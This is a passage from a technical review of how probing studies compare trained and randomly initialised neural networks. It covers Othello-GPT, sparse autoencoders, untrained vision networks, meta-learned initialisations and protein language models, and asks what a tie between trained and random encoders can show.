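Position is decodable from the start in transformers that have only the causal restriction, but we can't infer from this how they will use it after training. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) trained transformers on data in which position mattered at both ends of the sequence. Those with position embeddings learned the pattern at both ends, while those with only the causal restriction learned it only at the beginning.

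### Biases that come from one random draw

The variance signal appears in nearly every random copy, but other properties of untrained networks depend on the particular random weights. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave untrained transformers 10,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded which next token each network ranked most probable. A network with no preference among about 50,000 tokens would rank each one first about 0.002% of the time. In a GPT-2-style network with 1.2 billion weights, one token came first in 3.95% to 6.35% of the sequences, depending on their length. With a different seed, another token came first in 5.20% to 10.20%.

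Li and colleagues trace this to two parts of the architecture. The small network in each layer uses an activation function that treats positive and negative numbers differently, which pushes the vectors of unrelated sequences towards a common direction. Attention then averages within each sequence and strengthens the effect. The random seed determines which direction is favoured. The size of the effect varies greatly. In a small LLaMA-style network, the top token came first in only 0.06% to 0.09% of sequences, barely more than chance, which weakens Li and colleagues' claim that the effect is robust across architectures.

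These biases reportedly persist through training, strongly enough to distinguish trained models that differ only in their starting seed. This affects the probing comparison because a researcher who did not pretrain the network usually has to draw a new random encoder. A property that the trained network inherited from its original starting weights would be missing from the new encoder, and would therefore look learned.

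### Random transformers with trained embeddings

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, asked whether random layers can already carry out whole computations. They froze the layers of a two-layer transformer at random weights and trained only the parts at either end. These are the token and position embeddings that go in, and the output layer that turns the last vector into a score for each possible next token. The four tasks were:

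- modular addition, which is adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 199;
- needle in a haystack, which is finding a marker among up to 30 and returning the value that followed it;
- adding two ten-digit numbers;
- deciding whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced.

They also trained the output layer alone, leaving the embeddings random. That layer computes weighted sums of the final vector, as a linear probe does. Each figure is the median percentage of correct answers over ten runs at a width of 1,024.

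| Task | All weights trained | Embeddings and output layer trained | Output layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100 | 100 | 0.4 |
| Needle in a haystack | 100 | 100 | 17.7 |
| Ten-digit addition | 100 | 100 | 27.3 |
| Parentheses | 92.3 | 100 | 92.3 |

With trained embeddings, the random layers solved every task, and on ten-digit addition they beat a fully trained LSTM, which scored 53%. But with only the output layer trained, performance fell sharply on three of the four tasks. On modular addition, the model got 47.9% of the training examples right but only 0.4% of the test examples, which is about chance, so the output layer had memorised sums without learning to add. The parentheses task is weaker evidence either way, because a random transformer with a width of only 16 scored 87.3% on it once its embeddings were trained.

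Random layers did much worse on tasks that need more storage or more dimensions. Zhong and Andreas trained transformers of width 128 to memorise arbitrary values for 262,144 pairs of numbers. The fully trained transformer got 80.5% of the values right, and the one with only its embeddings trained got 4.5%. The second had fewer trainable weights, but it also stored less in each of them, 0.41 bits compared with 2.88. On simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 predicted text about as well as a fully trained one of width 32, though the random one's sentences were mostly grammatical. When random transformers had to imitate another transformer, their errors rose sharply once the target's width exceeded about 12 to 16.

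Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic abilities are present before training and need only a suitable encoding of the inputs. But that encoding contributes much of the solution. For modular addition, they trained about 204,000 parameters in the embeddings and output layer and kept 25 million frozen. The trained embeddings arranged the numbers around circles, as those of fully trained networks do. On a circle, adding two numbers amounts to adding two angles, and sums past 199 wrap around to the start. Training produced this arrangement, which the random layers could already operate on.

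The random layers could compute many functions, depending on which part of their input space the data occupied, and training the embeddings determined which one. In this respect the embeddings resemble a probe attached to the input side. A random encoder that keeps a pretrained model's embeddings, as in the ELMo comparison, differs because those embeddings were trained with the original layers and were not fitted to the random layers that replaced them.

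### Untrained vision networks

The idea that architecture matters more than training has a longer history in vision. As Zhong and Andreas recount, Jarrett and colleagues found in 2009 that a linear read-out of a random one-layer convolutional network did about as well on vision tasks as fully trained networks. In 2011, Saxe and colleagues found that training improved performance only slightly compared with changing the architecture. Both results predate the large image classifiers of the following decade.

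Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner compared such networks with the brain in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they built untrained convolutional, fully connected and transformer networks with very wide final layers. They then fitted a linear probe that maps each network's responses to recordings of brain activity in the visual areas of monkeys and people.

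All three kinds of untrained network improved somewhat as they grew wider, but the convolutional networks improved much more. In the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, some of them rivalled a trained AlexNet, a classic image classifier. In people, they came close to AlexNet's performance in early visual cortex and reached about 70% of it in higher areas. The transformers and fully connected networks remained well behind, even at the same width.

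Extra width helps a linear probe whatever the architecture, but it cannot explain a difference between networks of equal width. When Kazemian and colleagues removed the ReLUs from the convolutional networks, the scores fell sharply and extra width no longer helped. The scores also fell when they scrambled the pixels so that each filter saw scattered points instead of a small patch. The convolutional networks' advantage therefore depends on both the filters that look at neighbouring pixels and the ReLUs that follow them.

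However, the best untrained network was far worse than AlexNet at recognising scenes with a simple linear classifier. Its vectors were much better for predicting brain activity than scene type, so any claim that an architecture supplies something before training must specify which property it means.

*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) gives a further reason for caution. Leutenegger had earlier reported that an untrained convolutional network matched V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than a trained one did, but he traced that result to a choice in his analysis. He had compared how dissimilar pairs of images were in the network and in the brain without removing a response pattern common to all images, so the comparison largely reflected how strongly each image drove the responses overall. In one dataset the untrained network led by 0.116,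 but when he removed that overall strength from both sides of the comparison, the difference became −0.009. When he fitted regressions instead, the trained network was ahead in both datasets and at every level of spatial detail.

A baseline of brightness and contrast alone beat every network, trained or untrained, in those regressions. Leutenegger's preprint covers only small networks and V1, so it does not overturn the finding about wide networks and higher areas. But it shows that a good score in early visual cortex is little evidence about architecture until it is compared with the score from simple image features.

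Untrained vision networks also have structure in common with one another. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scored how far the dimensions found in one network recur in others. Untrained networks scored 0.223 among themselves and trained networks 0.196, but the structure shared by the untrained networks differed strongly from that shared by the trained ones. Training can therefore change what networks have in common while leaving them about as consistent with one another.

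Trained transformers fit the brain about as well as trained convolutional networks do, according to ScienceBlog's account of earlier work, although untrained transformers fit it poorly. We could not have predicted this from a comparison of untrained networks, because the result depends on what training does to each architecture.

### The functions that random networks compute

Random networks can still provide evidence about the second kind of bias if we study the functions they compute without a probe. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for small networks with two inputs and one output. They evaluated each network on a grid of points and displayed the outputs as a greyscale picture. Simple functions produce smooth pictures, while complex ones look like static.

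One of their measures breaks the picture into waves. If f̃(k) is the strength of the wave with frequency k, the complexity is the average frequency, weighted by strength:

C = Σ k f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k)

A function with nine tenths of its strength at frequency 1 and one tenth at frequency 10 has a complexity of 1.9, while one with equal strength at each frequency from 1 to 10 has a complexity of 5.5. Two other measures, one based on polynomials and the other on how much file compression shrinks the output, gave closely related results.

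Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. Networks with tanh or sine activations became much more complex as their depth or weights grew. Adding each layer's input to its output, as transformers do, reduced complexity, while multiplying internal signals together increased it. Width made no difference. A ReLU network can represent complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights that a random draw will almost never produce.

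This matters for training if training also tends to find the common functions. Teney and colleagues tested the link on a task where the answer depends on the remainder of a sum. They used three versions, each alternating between the two answers more rapidly than the last. ReLU networks fitted the training examples in all three but generalised only on the slowest. Scaling up the input to each activation let some networks with other activations generalise on all three, though the faster versions needed more scaling. Some activations failed at any scale, so matching the complexity of the task helped but was not enough.

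Teney and colleagues infer that the architecture is a common cause of the simplicity of a network's function before and after training. An alternative explanation is that a simple starting function causes a simple final one. To test this, they started training from a complex function in an architecture that favours simple ones, and training did not produce a complex solution. They do not claim that the architecture is the only cause, and accept that the training procedure may have its own biases.

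Most of their evidence comes from small networks, but they also generated text from untrained copies of GPT-2. The text was more repetitive than random sequences would be, and changing the activation function shifted its complexity much as it had in the small networks. The strong token preferences that Li and colleagues found could explain some of that repetition.

### Changing the starting weights

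Teney and colleagues drew the starting weights at random, so they could not say how much of a bias would survive a deliberate choice of weights. Bencomo and colleagues varied the two separately. They used meta-learning, a procedure that trains a network's starting weights so that it will learn new tasks quickly. Let θ be the starting weights and α the step sizes, one for each weight. Given a few examples of a task, the network takes one step:

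θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the gradient of its error on the examples, and ⊙ means each weight uses its own step size. The procedure tests θ′ on further examples from the same task and adjusts θ and α, but not the architecture, to reduce the average error over many tasks.

Bencomo and colleagues trained 430 models this way, using four architectures. In one experiment, the models learned a concept, such as "red and square", from five labelled pictures. In another, they classified handwritten characters into 20 classes after seeing five examples of each. The researchers compared the results with those of standard random starting weights after 200 ordinary training steps. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

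| Architecture | Concepts, random start | Concepts, meta-learned start | Characters, random start | Characters, meta-learned start | Characters, start meta-learned on ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 63.5 | 82.3 | 28.5 | 75.3 | 60.1 |
| Convolutional | 71.7 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 94.9 | 89.8 |
| LSTM | 71.5 | 84.9 | 8.3 | 26.0 | 10.7 |
| Transformer | 71.6 | 85.8 | 11.9 | 89.6 | 55.4 |

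Meta-learning the starting weights reduced the gap between the best and worst architectures on concepts from 8.2 points to 3.5. On characters, it reduced a convolutional network's lead over a transformer from 62 points with random starting weights to 5. With other starting weights, the same transformer did better than the randomly started convolutional network, so its poor result from random weights doesn't show that transformers are badly suited to recognising characters from a few examples.

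The architecture still mattered. LSTMs remained poor at characters, and when meta-learning used only ancient alphabets, the transformer lost over a third of its accuracy while the convolutional network lost about a twentieth. In a third experiment, on modular arithmetic, every architecture failed on divisors from 21 to 40 after meta-learning with divisors up to 20. With 20 examples of the new task, the meta-learned networks had larger errors after ten steps than randomly started ones. Their starting weights carried over assumptions from the earlier tasks that were wrong for the new ones.

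Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with the starting weights, except when a task lies far from those used in meta-learning. A researcher who has observed a bias only with the usual random weights therefore cannot attribute it to the architecture alone, because the observation reflects the joint effect of the architecture, the distribution of starting weights and the training procedure. To attribute the bias to the architecture, the researcher would need to show that it persists when the starting weights change.

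This result is limited because the starting weights came from thousands of rounds of training on related tasks. These weights show what an architecture can be made to do, but an ordinary random draw is very unlikely to produce them. Meta-learning also tuned the step sizes, so the narrower gaps are not due to the starting weights alone. For a randomly started network, it is still reasonable to attribute a bias to the architecture together with its standard initialisation.

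Starting weights can affect results through both their overall size and their exact arrangement. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) separated the two by shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer before further training, which keeps every value but destroys the arrangement. On needle-in-a-haystack and addition tasks, shuffling removed much of the benefit of pretraining, which therefore depended on the arrangement. The same shuffle would be a useful second control in probing, because a shuffled copy differs from the pretrained encoder only in the arrangement of its weights, whereas a fresh random draw can also differ in their size.

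## Does a tie show that pretraining taught nothing about the property?

A tie shows only that pretraining did not raise one probe's score on one set of labels. The network may still have learned the property during pretraining, but in different terms from those the labels use, or in a form the probe cannot detect. Both happened with a network that learned the rules of a board game.

### The Othello board

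In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the current colours, and a disc may change colour many times in a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer with 512-number vectors to continue lists of Othello moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for every tile except the four in the centre, which are filled at the start. The network, Othello-GPT, was not given the board, the rules or which player made each move. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from championship games. After training on the random games, the network's top-ranked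 next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games cannot explain this, because a version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02% on sequences it had never seen.

The network presumably tracks the board to predict legal moves this well. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty, and ran the same probes on a randomly initialized copy. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later probed the same trained network with different labels in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The table gives the probes' error rates as percentages, from the best layer to the worst.

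| Network | Linear probe, black/white/empty | Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | Linear probe, mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random copy | 26.7–28.9 | 25.4–26.4 | – |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6–24.3 | 9.4–12.8 | – |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4–23.1 | 1.7–11.3 | 0.4–9.1 |

With the linear probe, the random copy trailed the trained networks by 2.5 to 7.4 points, depending on the layer and the training games. Li and colleagues called the improvement marginal, and it would count as a tie under a margin of eight points.

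Most of the linear probe's score comes from detecting which tiles are occupied, which is easier than detecting the colour of the discs. Discs never leave the board, so a tile stays occupied once someone plays there, and a linear probe could detect this from the list of moves without any network. Always answering "empty" is wrong 47% of the time, so on average 47% of the tiles are occupied. A probe that identified every occupied tile but guessed each disc's colour at random would be wrong 23.5% of the time. The linear probes on the trained networks were wrong 20.4% to 24.3% of the time, so they detected which tiles were occupied and almost nothing about colour. The random copy came close because it preserved most of the same information about past moves.

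A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer widened the gap between the trained and random networks to as much as 24.5 points. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

### Mine and theirs

Nanda and colleagues found that it did have a linear form. They kept the linear probe but changed the labels from black, white and empty to mine, theirs and empty, where "mine" means the colour of the current player. The probe was then 99.6% accurate at the best layer. With the old labels, their linear probes never exceeded 75.0%.

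The two sets of labels carry the same information if one knows whose turn it is. Let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, and let m be +1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's. A disc is black when m × t is +1 and white when it is −1. If the network stores m and t along separate directions, a linear probe can read either of them but not their product, for the same reason it can't compute "exactly one of two". The nonlinear probe recovered black and white because its hidden layer can compute the product.

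The relative labels also suit the network's task better. A legal move traps their discs between two of mine, whichever colour I am playing, so a network that represents ownership needs only one version of the rule. With absolute colours, it would need separate versions for black and white, or a way of switching between them. Some of the network's attention heads attend only to every other move, and therefore to one player's moves, which fits this account.

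Nanda and colleagues also probed a random network and report accuracies of 34% to 37%. That baseline is too low to be informative, since always answering "empty" would be right about 53% of the time. But Li and colleagues' results make a tie on the new labels very unlikely. If a linear probe could tell "mine" from "theirs" in the random copy, their nonlinear probe should have been able to recover black and white by combining ownership with whose turn it was, as it did in the trained network. Instead, the nonlinear probe was wrong at least 25.4% of the time on the random copy.

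### Editing the board

To find out whether the network uses what the probe reads, Li and colleagues changed its internal states in the middle of a game. They chose one tile, for example a white disc to be turned black, and adjusted the state x until the probe reported the new board:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L is the error between the probe's output and the desired board, and α is the step size. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because attention would otherwise bring back information about the old board from earlier moves. Then they checked whether the network's predictions matched the legal moves on the edited board.

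Nanda and colleagues replaced this procedure with a single addition in each layer. To make a tile "mine", they added a constant multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that tile. To measure errors, they took the network's top N predictions, where N was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 test positions, the average was 2.72 errors with no edit, 0.12 with the nonlinear probe's edit and 0.10 with the addition. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

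These edits show that the network relies on the directions the probe found. They work even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network was not simply recalling a similar game. The network also has other ways to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it often ranks the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the one where a probe can recover the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few tiles are empty. Editing the board in late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors on average.

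So the near tie on black and white was a sound result about absolute colours and linear probes. Inferring from it that training taught the network nothing about the board would have been a mistake, because the probe was trained to predict the wrong variable. Testing only the obvious variables doesn't rule out this mistake. Nanda and colleagues found, for example, that the network also encodes which discs the latest move flipped, which few people would have thought to test first.

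### A network that designs molecules

A tie can also arise when the input already makes the property easy to read. A S and colleagues studied SynFlowNet, a network that builds molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and known chemical reactions. Training rewarded the network for building molecules with a high drug-likeness score, which a fixed formula computes from properties such as size and polarity. The researchers recorded the network's vectors for 32,054 molecules, trained linear probes to predict eleven chemical properties from them, and did the same with an untrained copy.

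The untrained copy scored within 0.036 of the trained network on every property. For numerical properties, the score is R², the share of the variation that the probe accounts for. On drug-likeness, the property that training had rewarded, R² was 0.581 for the untrained copy and 0.586 for the trained network. The untrained copy scored slightly higher on molecular size and weight. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored at chance, so the probes had not simply memorised their training examples.

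All of these properties follow from the molecule's structure, which both networks receive as input. Some scores left little or no room for training to improve them, so a tie on those properties doesn't show what training could have added. Size reached an R² of 0.996, and the probe for halogens, a group of elements that includes chlorine, ranked every molecule containing a halogen above every molecule without one. Drug-likeness scores were well below the maximum, but a linear probe given standard counts and fingerprints of the molecule, without any network, scored 0.612, slightly better than both networks.

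Training did change the network's abilities, because the trained network generates drug-like molecules and the untrained one cannot. A S and colleagues conclude that these probes are "insensitive to what training accomplished". That is a narrower conclusion than saying the network "never learned" drug-likeness. The network's task was to choose the next step in building a molecule, and a formula outside the network scored the finished molecule. It could have learned which steps lead to drug-like molecules without making the finished molecule's score any easier for a probe to read. None of the eleven probes tested the choice of steps. A better probe would take a half-built molecule and predict which next step is likely to lead to a high score.

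A causal test could have helped here, as it did with Othello, but the trained weights no longer exist and only the recorded vectors remain. A S and colleagues could remove features from those vectors and see what happened to the probes, but they couldn't run the network on the altered vectors to see whether it would design different molecules.

### Features without chosen labels

In both cases a researcher had to decide in advance which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder avoids that decision. It is a small network trained to rewrite another network's vectors as combinations of a few items from a long list. Given a vector h, it computes

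z = σ(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂z + b₂

where z is a much longer list of numbers than h, and σ is a function that sets most of them to zero. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. In a typical setting, h has 768 numbers and z has 16,384, of which only the 64 largest stay active for any one token. Each entry of z is called a feature, and the matching column of W₂, its direction, is what the feature contributes to the vector. The columns together form the dictionary. The hope is that each feature corresponds to something a person would recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical construction.

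Because there are so many features, researchers usually have a language model interpret them. The model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description. Researchers then test the description by giving the model passages with certain words marked and asking it to judge, from the description, whether those words activate the feature. An unhelpful description scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

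Heap and colleagues tested whether these scores can distinguish a trained transformer from a random one. They used the Pythia language models, whose developers published the weights from before training, so one of the random encoders was the exact starting point w₀. The others had weights redrawn at random to match the mean and variance of each trained matrix, and some of these kept the trained embeddings. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model tested, which has 6.9 billion weights, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest, which has 70 million.

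When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, the scores fell nearly to chance. The high scores therefore depend on a word having the same embedding each time. Random layers do not destroy this consistency, which helps explain the overlap in scores. Suppose that a feature is active only on the word "Tuesday". A language model will describe it correctly, and the description will get a high score, whether or not the layers were trained. The score measures how well a description predicts a feature's activity, so even a feature that training did nothing to create can get a perfect score.

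The trained and random models tied on description scores, but another measure showed that they had different kinds of features. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activity across different tokens, which is 0 bits for a feature active on a single token and 3 bits for one active equally on eight. In the trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features there respond to meaning more than to particular words. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way.

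The choice of random network affected the comparison too. On several measures, models with redrawn weights were closer to the trained model than the model with its original starting weights was, especially at larger sizes. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because training changes the size of the weights, and their method of redrawing kept the trained size. Comparing a trained model with a redrawn or shuffled version isolates what the arrangement of the weights contributes, but measuring how much training changed the score requires a comparison with the starting weights.

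### Random dictionaries

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) always uses a trained transformer, but freezes part of some autoencoders' weights at random values. In one comparison, the best frozen version explained 7.8% less of the variation in the transformer's vectors than a fully trained autoencoder. It did 4.0% worse when a probe could use only its single best feature, and 1.0% better on causal editing, which tests whether changing features has the intended effect. In the other comparisons, the difference in causal editing ranged from 0.5% worse to 2.3% better.

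This near tie shows that these measures depend little on what the autoencoder learned. It cannot show that the transformer learned nothing, since nobody randomised the transformer. A successful edit is weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the features the transformer uses, because a largely random set of directions allowed edits that were about as successful. The evidence for Othello was more specific, because the probe's directions corresponded to particular tiles and the edits produced the legal moves for the new board.

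### Features that recur and features that group words

If a feature reflects something definite in the network, another autoencoder trained on the same vectors should find it again. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights, on vectors from one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as found again if the cosine similarity between its direction and one in another autoencoder was at least 0.7. A feature's reappearance rate is

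p = (number of other autoencoders in which it reappears) / 95

In the trained GPT-2, about half of the features had a recurrence rate of at least 0.95, and about a tenth had a rate of at most 0.05. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a random GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply and unstable ones dominated, over a wide range of similarity thresholds. Many of the random model's features still had high description scores. A trained and a random model could therefore tie on those scores and still differ greatly in how often their features recur.

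The unstable features of the trained GPT-2 resemble the single-token features that Heap and colleagues found in random models. The word "substring", meaning a fragment of a word, appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11.3% for stable features. The word "phrase" appeared in 32.0% of the descriptions of stable features, compared with 4.1% for unstable features. Removing stable features also damaged the transformer's next-word predictions much more than removing unstable ones.

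A feature that fails to recur may still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from known features, some of which lay in a shared plane. The autoencoders found the plane reliably but divided it up differently each time, so those features reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though all of them were in the data. The molecule network was trained, yet its features matched those from other autoencoder runs with an average similarity of only 0.237, barely above the 0.214 expected by chance. Low recurrence therefore can't establish that training taught nothing, just as a high description score can't establish that it taught something.

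*The Signs Were Always There* reports an even sharper contrast between trained and untrained networks. It feeds single tokens into a language model, without an autoencoder, and records only whether each number in the resulting vector is positive or negative. A concept such as "animal" counts as detectable if the sign of at least one number separates animal words from the rest of the vocabulary with a score of 0.75 or more. All 175 concepts were detectable in both the trained Gemma 3-4B and the trained Qwen 3.5-4B, but none were in untrained copies. The trained Mistral 7B had 168 detectable concepts out of the 171 that could be tested, and the untrained one had 11. A search that started from 200 words instead of chosen concepts found no word groups in the untrained Gemma and Qwen, and only one in the untrained Mistral, which contained "widely", "itched" and "installed".

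This does not contradict Heap and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. A random network gives each word a consistent vector, which is enough for a feature that detects a single word. A feature for animals has to treat "dog" and "cat" alike, and random embeddings place them no closer together than any other pair of words. Both kinds of feature get full description scores, but only the second kind passes the test with 175 concepts.

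Even so, we cannot attribute the contrast to the layers alone, because the untrained copies had random embeddings as well as random layers. The trained embeddings of Gemma and Qwen passed the test on all 175 concepts before any layer had processed them, so random layers on top of trained embeddings might also have passed on many concepts. The study also used only one random draw per model, although a difference between 175 concepts and none is unlikely to depend on the draw.

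### What would support "never learned"

It is still possible to find evidence that training taught a network nothing about a property, but a researcher who wants to claim this has to look for a difference in the places where these studies found one.

To support the conclusion that pretraining taught nothing about the property, a tie should hold across label encodings, including those that suit the network's own task. For a game, these should include ownership as well as colour. For a network that builds something step by step, they should include what a partial product will lead to as well as the properties of the finished product. No list of encodings is complete, so the conclusion applies only to the encodings tested.

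The tie should also hold across probe sizes. A weak probe may miss a learned property in both networks, as the linear probe did with black and white, while a strong probe may construct the property from either network. If the networks also tie at every size in between, neither a weak probe nor a strong one is enough to explain the tie on its own.

A tie also has to hold when the probe has less training data. Cutting that data greatly widened the gap between Zhang and Bowman's random and trained LSTMs. Description length can combine a probe's performance at increasing amounts of data into a single number. The scores need room to differ, so a tie near perfect accuracy or near chance doesn't show that pretraining taught nothing about the property.

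The comparison needs several random encoders. If training made no difference, the trained encoder's score would be like one more random draw, and it would rank above all k random encoders by luck with probability 1/(k + 1). With four random encoders that probability is 1 in 5, however large the gap in scores, and lowering it to 1 in 20 takes nineteen. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this form for repeated training runs. An experiment with few random encoders has little chance of showing a difference by ranks alone, so its failure to do so is weak evidence that there is none.

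Chen and colleagues compared a language model before and after further training by recording which features were active together. After light reinforcement learning, the change was no larger than the differences between repeated runs, yet the model had become more accurate at its task. They therefore call the result a non-detection rather than an absence of change. They also insist on a positive control, a change that the same method does detect, which in their study was supervised fine-tuning. A probing study could use a property that training is known to affect. If the method can't separate trained from random encoders on that property, its ties on other properties are uninformative.

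The last requirement is a null causal test, in which changing the property in the network's internal state leaves its output unchanged. This too needs a positive control, because an edit can fail for reasons unrelated to the property. In *The Signs Were Always There*, pushing signs towards a concept had no effect on the model's output, while flipping them away from it lowered the scores of the concept's words by 5 to 22 on average. Flipping worked only when it changed more than about 200 to 500 numbers at once. Someone who tried only the first kind of edit, or flipped only a hundred numbers, would have concluded that the model did not use those signs.

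The molecule network comes closest to a null result, since it ties with its untrained copy on eleven properties. But the comparison used only linear probes, one split of the data and one random draw of the weights. A S and colleagues argue that another draw would not make a gap of 0.005 meaningful. They may be right, but in the EEG comparison two draws of the same random encoder differed on average by nearly as much as the largest gap they found. They have shown only that training barely changed how well a linear probe can read these properties from finished molecules.

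## Which measurements tell the explanations apart?

Comparing a random encoder with a pretrained one shows how much pretraining added to a probe's score, but not where the rest of the score came from. The rest could come from the input or the architecture, since both encoders share them. To separate these two sources, a researcher can train the same kind of probe on simple features of the input, without an encoder.

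### Three scores from one probe

The three probes need the same design, labels, training examples and test examples, so that only the vectors differ. For part of speech, the input features could be the word itself and its two neighbours on either side. The scores below are invented, with 0.50 as chance and 1 as perfect. Two scores tie if they differ by less than 0.03.

| Input features | Random encoder | Pretrained encoder | Likeliest source of the pretrained score |
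|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | The input and the probe |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.91 | The architecture |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.91 | Learning |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.91 | The input, which training kept readable |

If the probe scores 0.90 on the raw features, 0.90 on the random encoder and 0.91 on the pretrained encoder, it does about as well without an encoder as with one. But it may only have memorised each word's usual tag, as probes did with random tags. The researcher can check this by removing some words from the probe's training data and testing it on only those words. Suppose the scores become 0.55, 0.56 and 0.88. Then the pretrained encoder places these words near familiar words of the same class, while the raw features and the random encoder do not. The first test missed this learned property because it used words whose tags the probe could look up.

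The pattern 0.60/0.62/0.91 is the best evidence for learning, but it depends on which input features were chosen. A richer list of features might have scored 0.85. The pattern also doesn't show what training did. Training may have taught the network the property or something that usually accompanies it, or it may only have given the weights a more suitable size.

Real scores often fall between these patterns, for example at 0.60/0.75/0.91. These scores show that random weights can reach 0.75, but they don't justify crediting the first difference (0.15) to the architecture and the second (0.16) to training. The pretrained network may have reached 0.91 in a different way, without using anything the random layers supply.

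### A generic random network as a fourth comparison

The architecture may not explain the pattern 0.60/0.90/0.91, because a random encoder differs from the raw features in two ways. It connects the inputs in a particular arrangement, such as attention or convolutional filters, and it turns them into hundreds of new nonlinear features. The new features alone can raise a linear probe's score, as a single ReLU unit did for "exactly one of two".

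The researcher therefore needs a random network with the encoder's width but not its structure. This network multiplies the same input features by a random matrix, applies a ReLU, and outputs as many numbers as the encoder does. Equal width also gives the probes the same number of weights. If this generic network scores 0.89, the encoder's attention or convolution did not matter, and width and nonlinearity explain the score. If it scores 0.62, something in the encoder's structure raised the score to 0.90. Until someone runs this comparison, both explanations fit the pattern equally well.

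Kazemian and colleagues made this kind of comparison between untrained convolutional and fully connected networks of the same width. If the convolutional networks do better, that shows only that their design as a whole helps. Finding out which parts matter takes further experiments that disable one part at a time, which Kazemian and colleagues also ran.

### Four scores for protein models

Li, Amini and colleagues (2024) came close to the full scheme in *Feature Reuse and Scaling*, a study of protein language models. These networks learn by filling in missing amino acids in millions of protein sequences, and biologists then use their vectors to predict other properties. To find out why this helps, the researchers ran 370 experiments with two families of networks, the ESM transformers and the convolutional CARP networks. Their main analyses used linear probes.

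For each task, they trained a probe on a one-hot encoding of the amino acids, on the pretrained network, on three copies with random weights, and on three copies with the pretrained weights shuffled. The shuffled copies should do as well as the pretrained network if pretraining helps only by giving the weights a suitable size.

This selection from their results includes a close match for each of the first three invented patterns. The first row gives accuracy, and the others give the correlation between predicted and actual rankings.

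| Task | Network | One-hot input | Random copies | Shuffled copies | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary structure | ESM-1b | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Binding of GB1, trained on one or two mutations | ESM-1b | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Virus viability, trained on one mutation | ESM-85M | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Virus viability, trained on one mutation | CARP-640M | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
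| Virus viability, trained on one or two mutations | CARP-76M | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Melting temperature | ESM-1b | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.58 |

Only the pretrained network does well at predicting secondary structure (whether each amino acid sits in a helix, a strand or a coil), so its success comes from what it learned in pretraining. For predicting the binding of GB1, a small protein domain, the probe had 381 training examples and did as well with the one-hot encoding as with ESM-1b.

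The viability task is to predict which mutated virus shells still work. With ESM-85M, the random copies match the pretrained network, and both score far higher than the one-hot list. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement on this task entirely to inductive biases and the number of parameters. They did not test a generic random network, so they cannot separate the two. But their own results are evidence against size, because random copies of the smallest CARP network, 128 numbers wide, scored 0.44, while those of the largest, 1,280 wide, scored 0.21.

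With CARP-640M, the same task looks more like learning, since the pretrained network scored twice as high as its random copies. The random scores had a standard deviation of 0.12 across three draws, which makes it hard for any difference to reach statistical significance. Li and colleagues base their conclusion on the lack of a significant difference, which is weaker evidence than equal scores would be. The explanation may differ between the two architectures.

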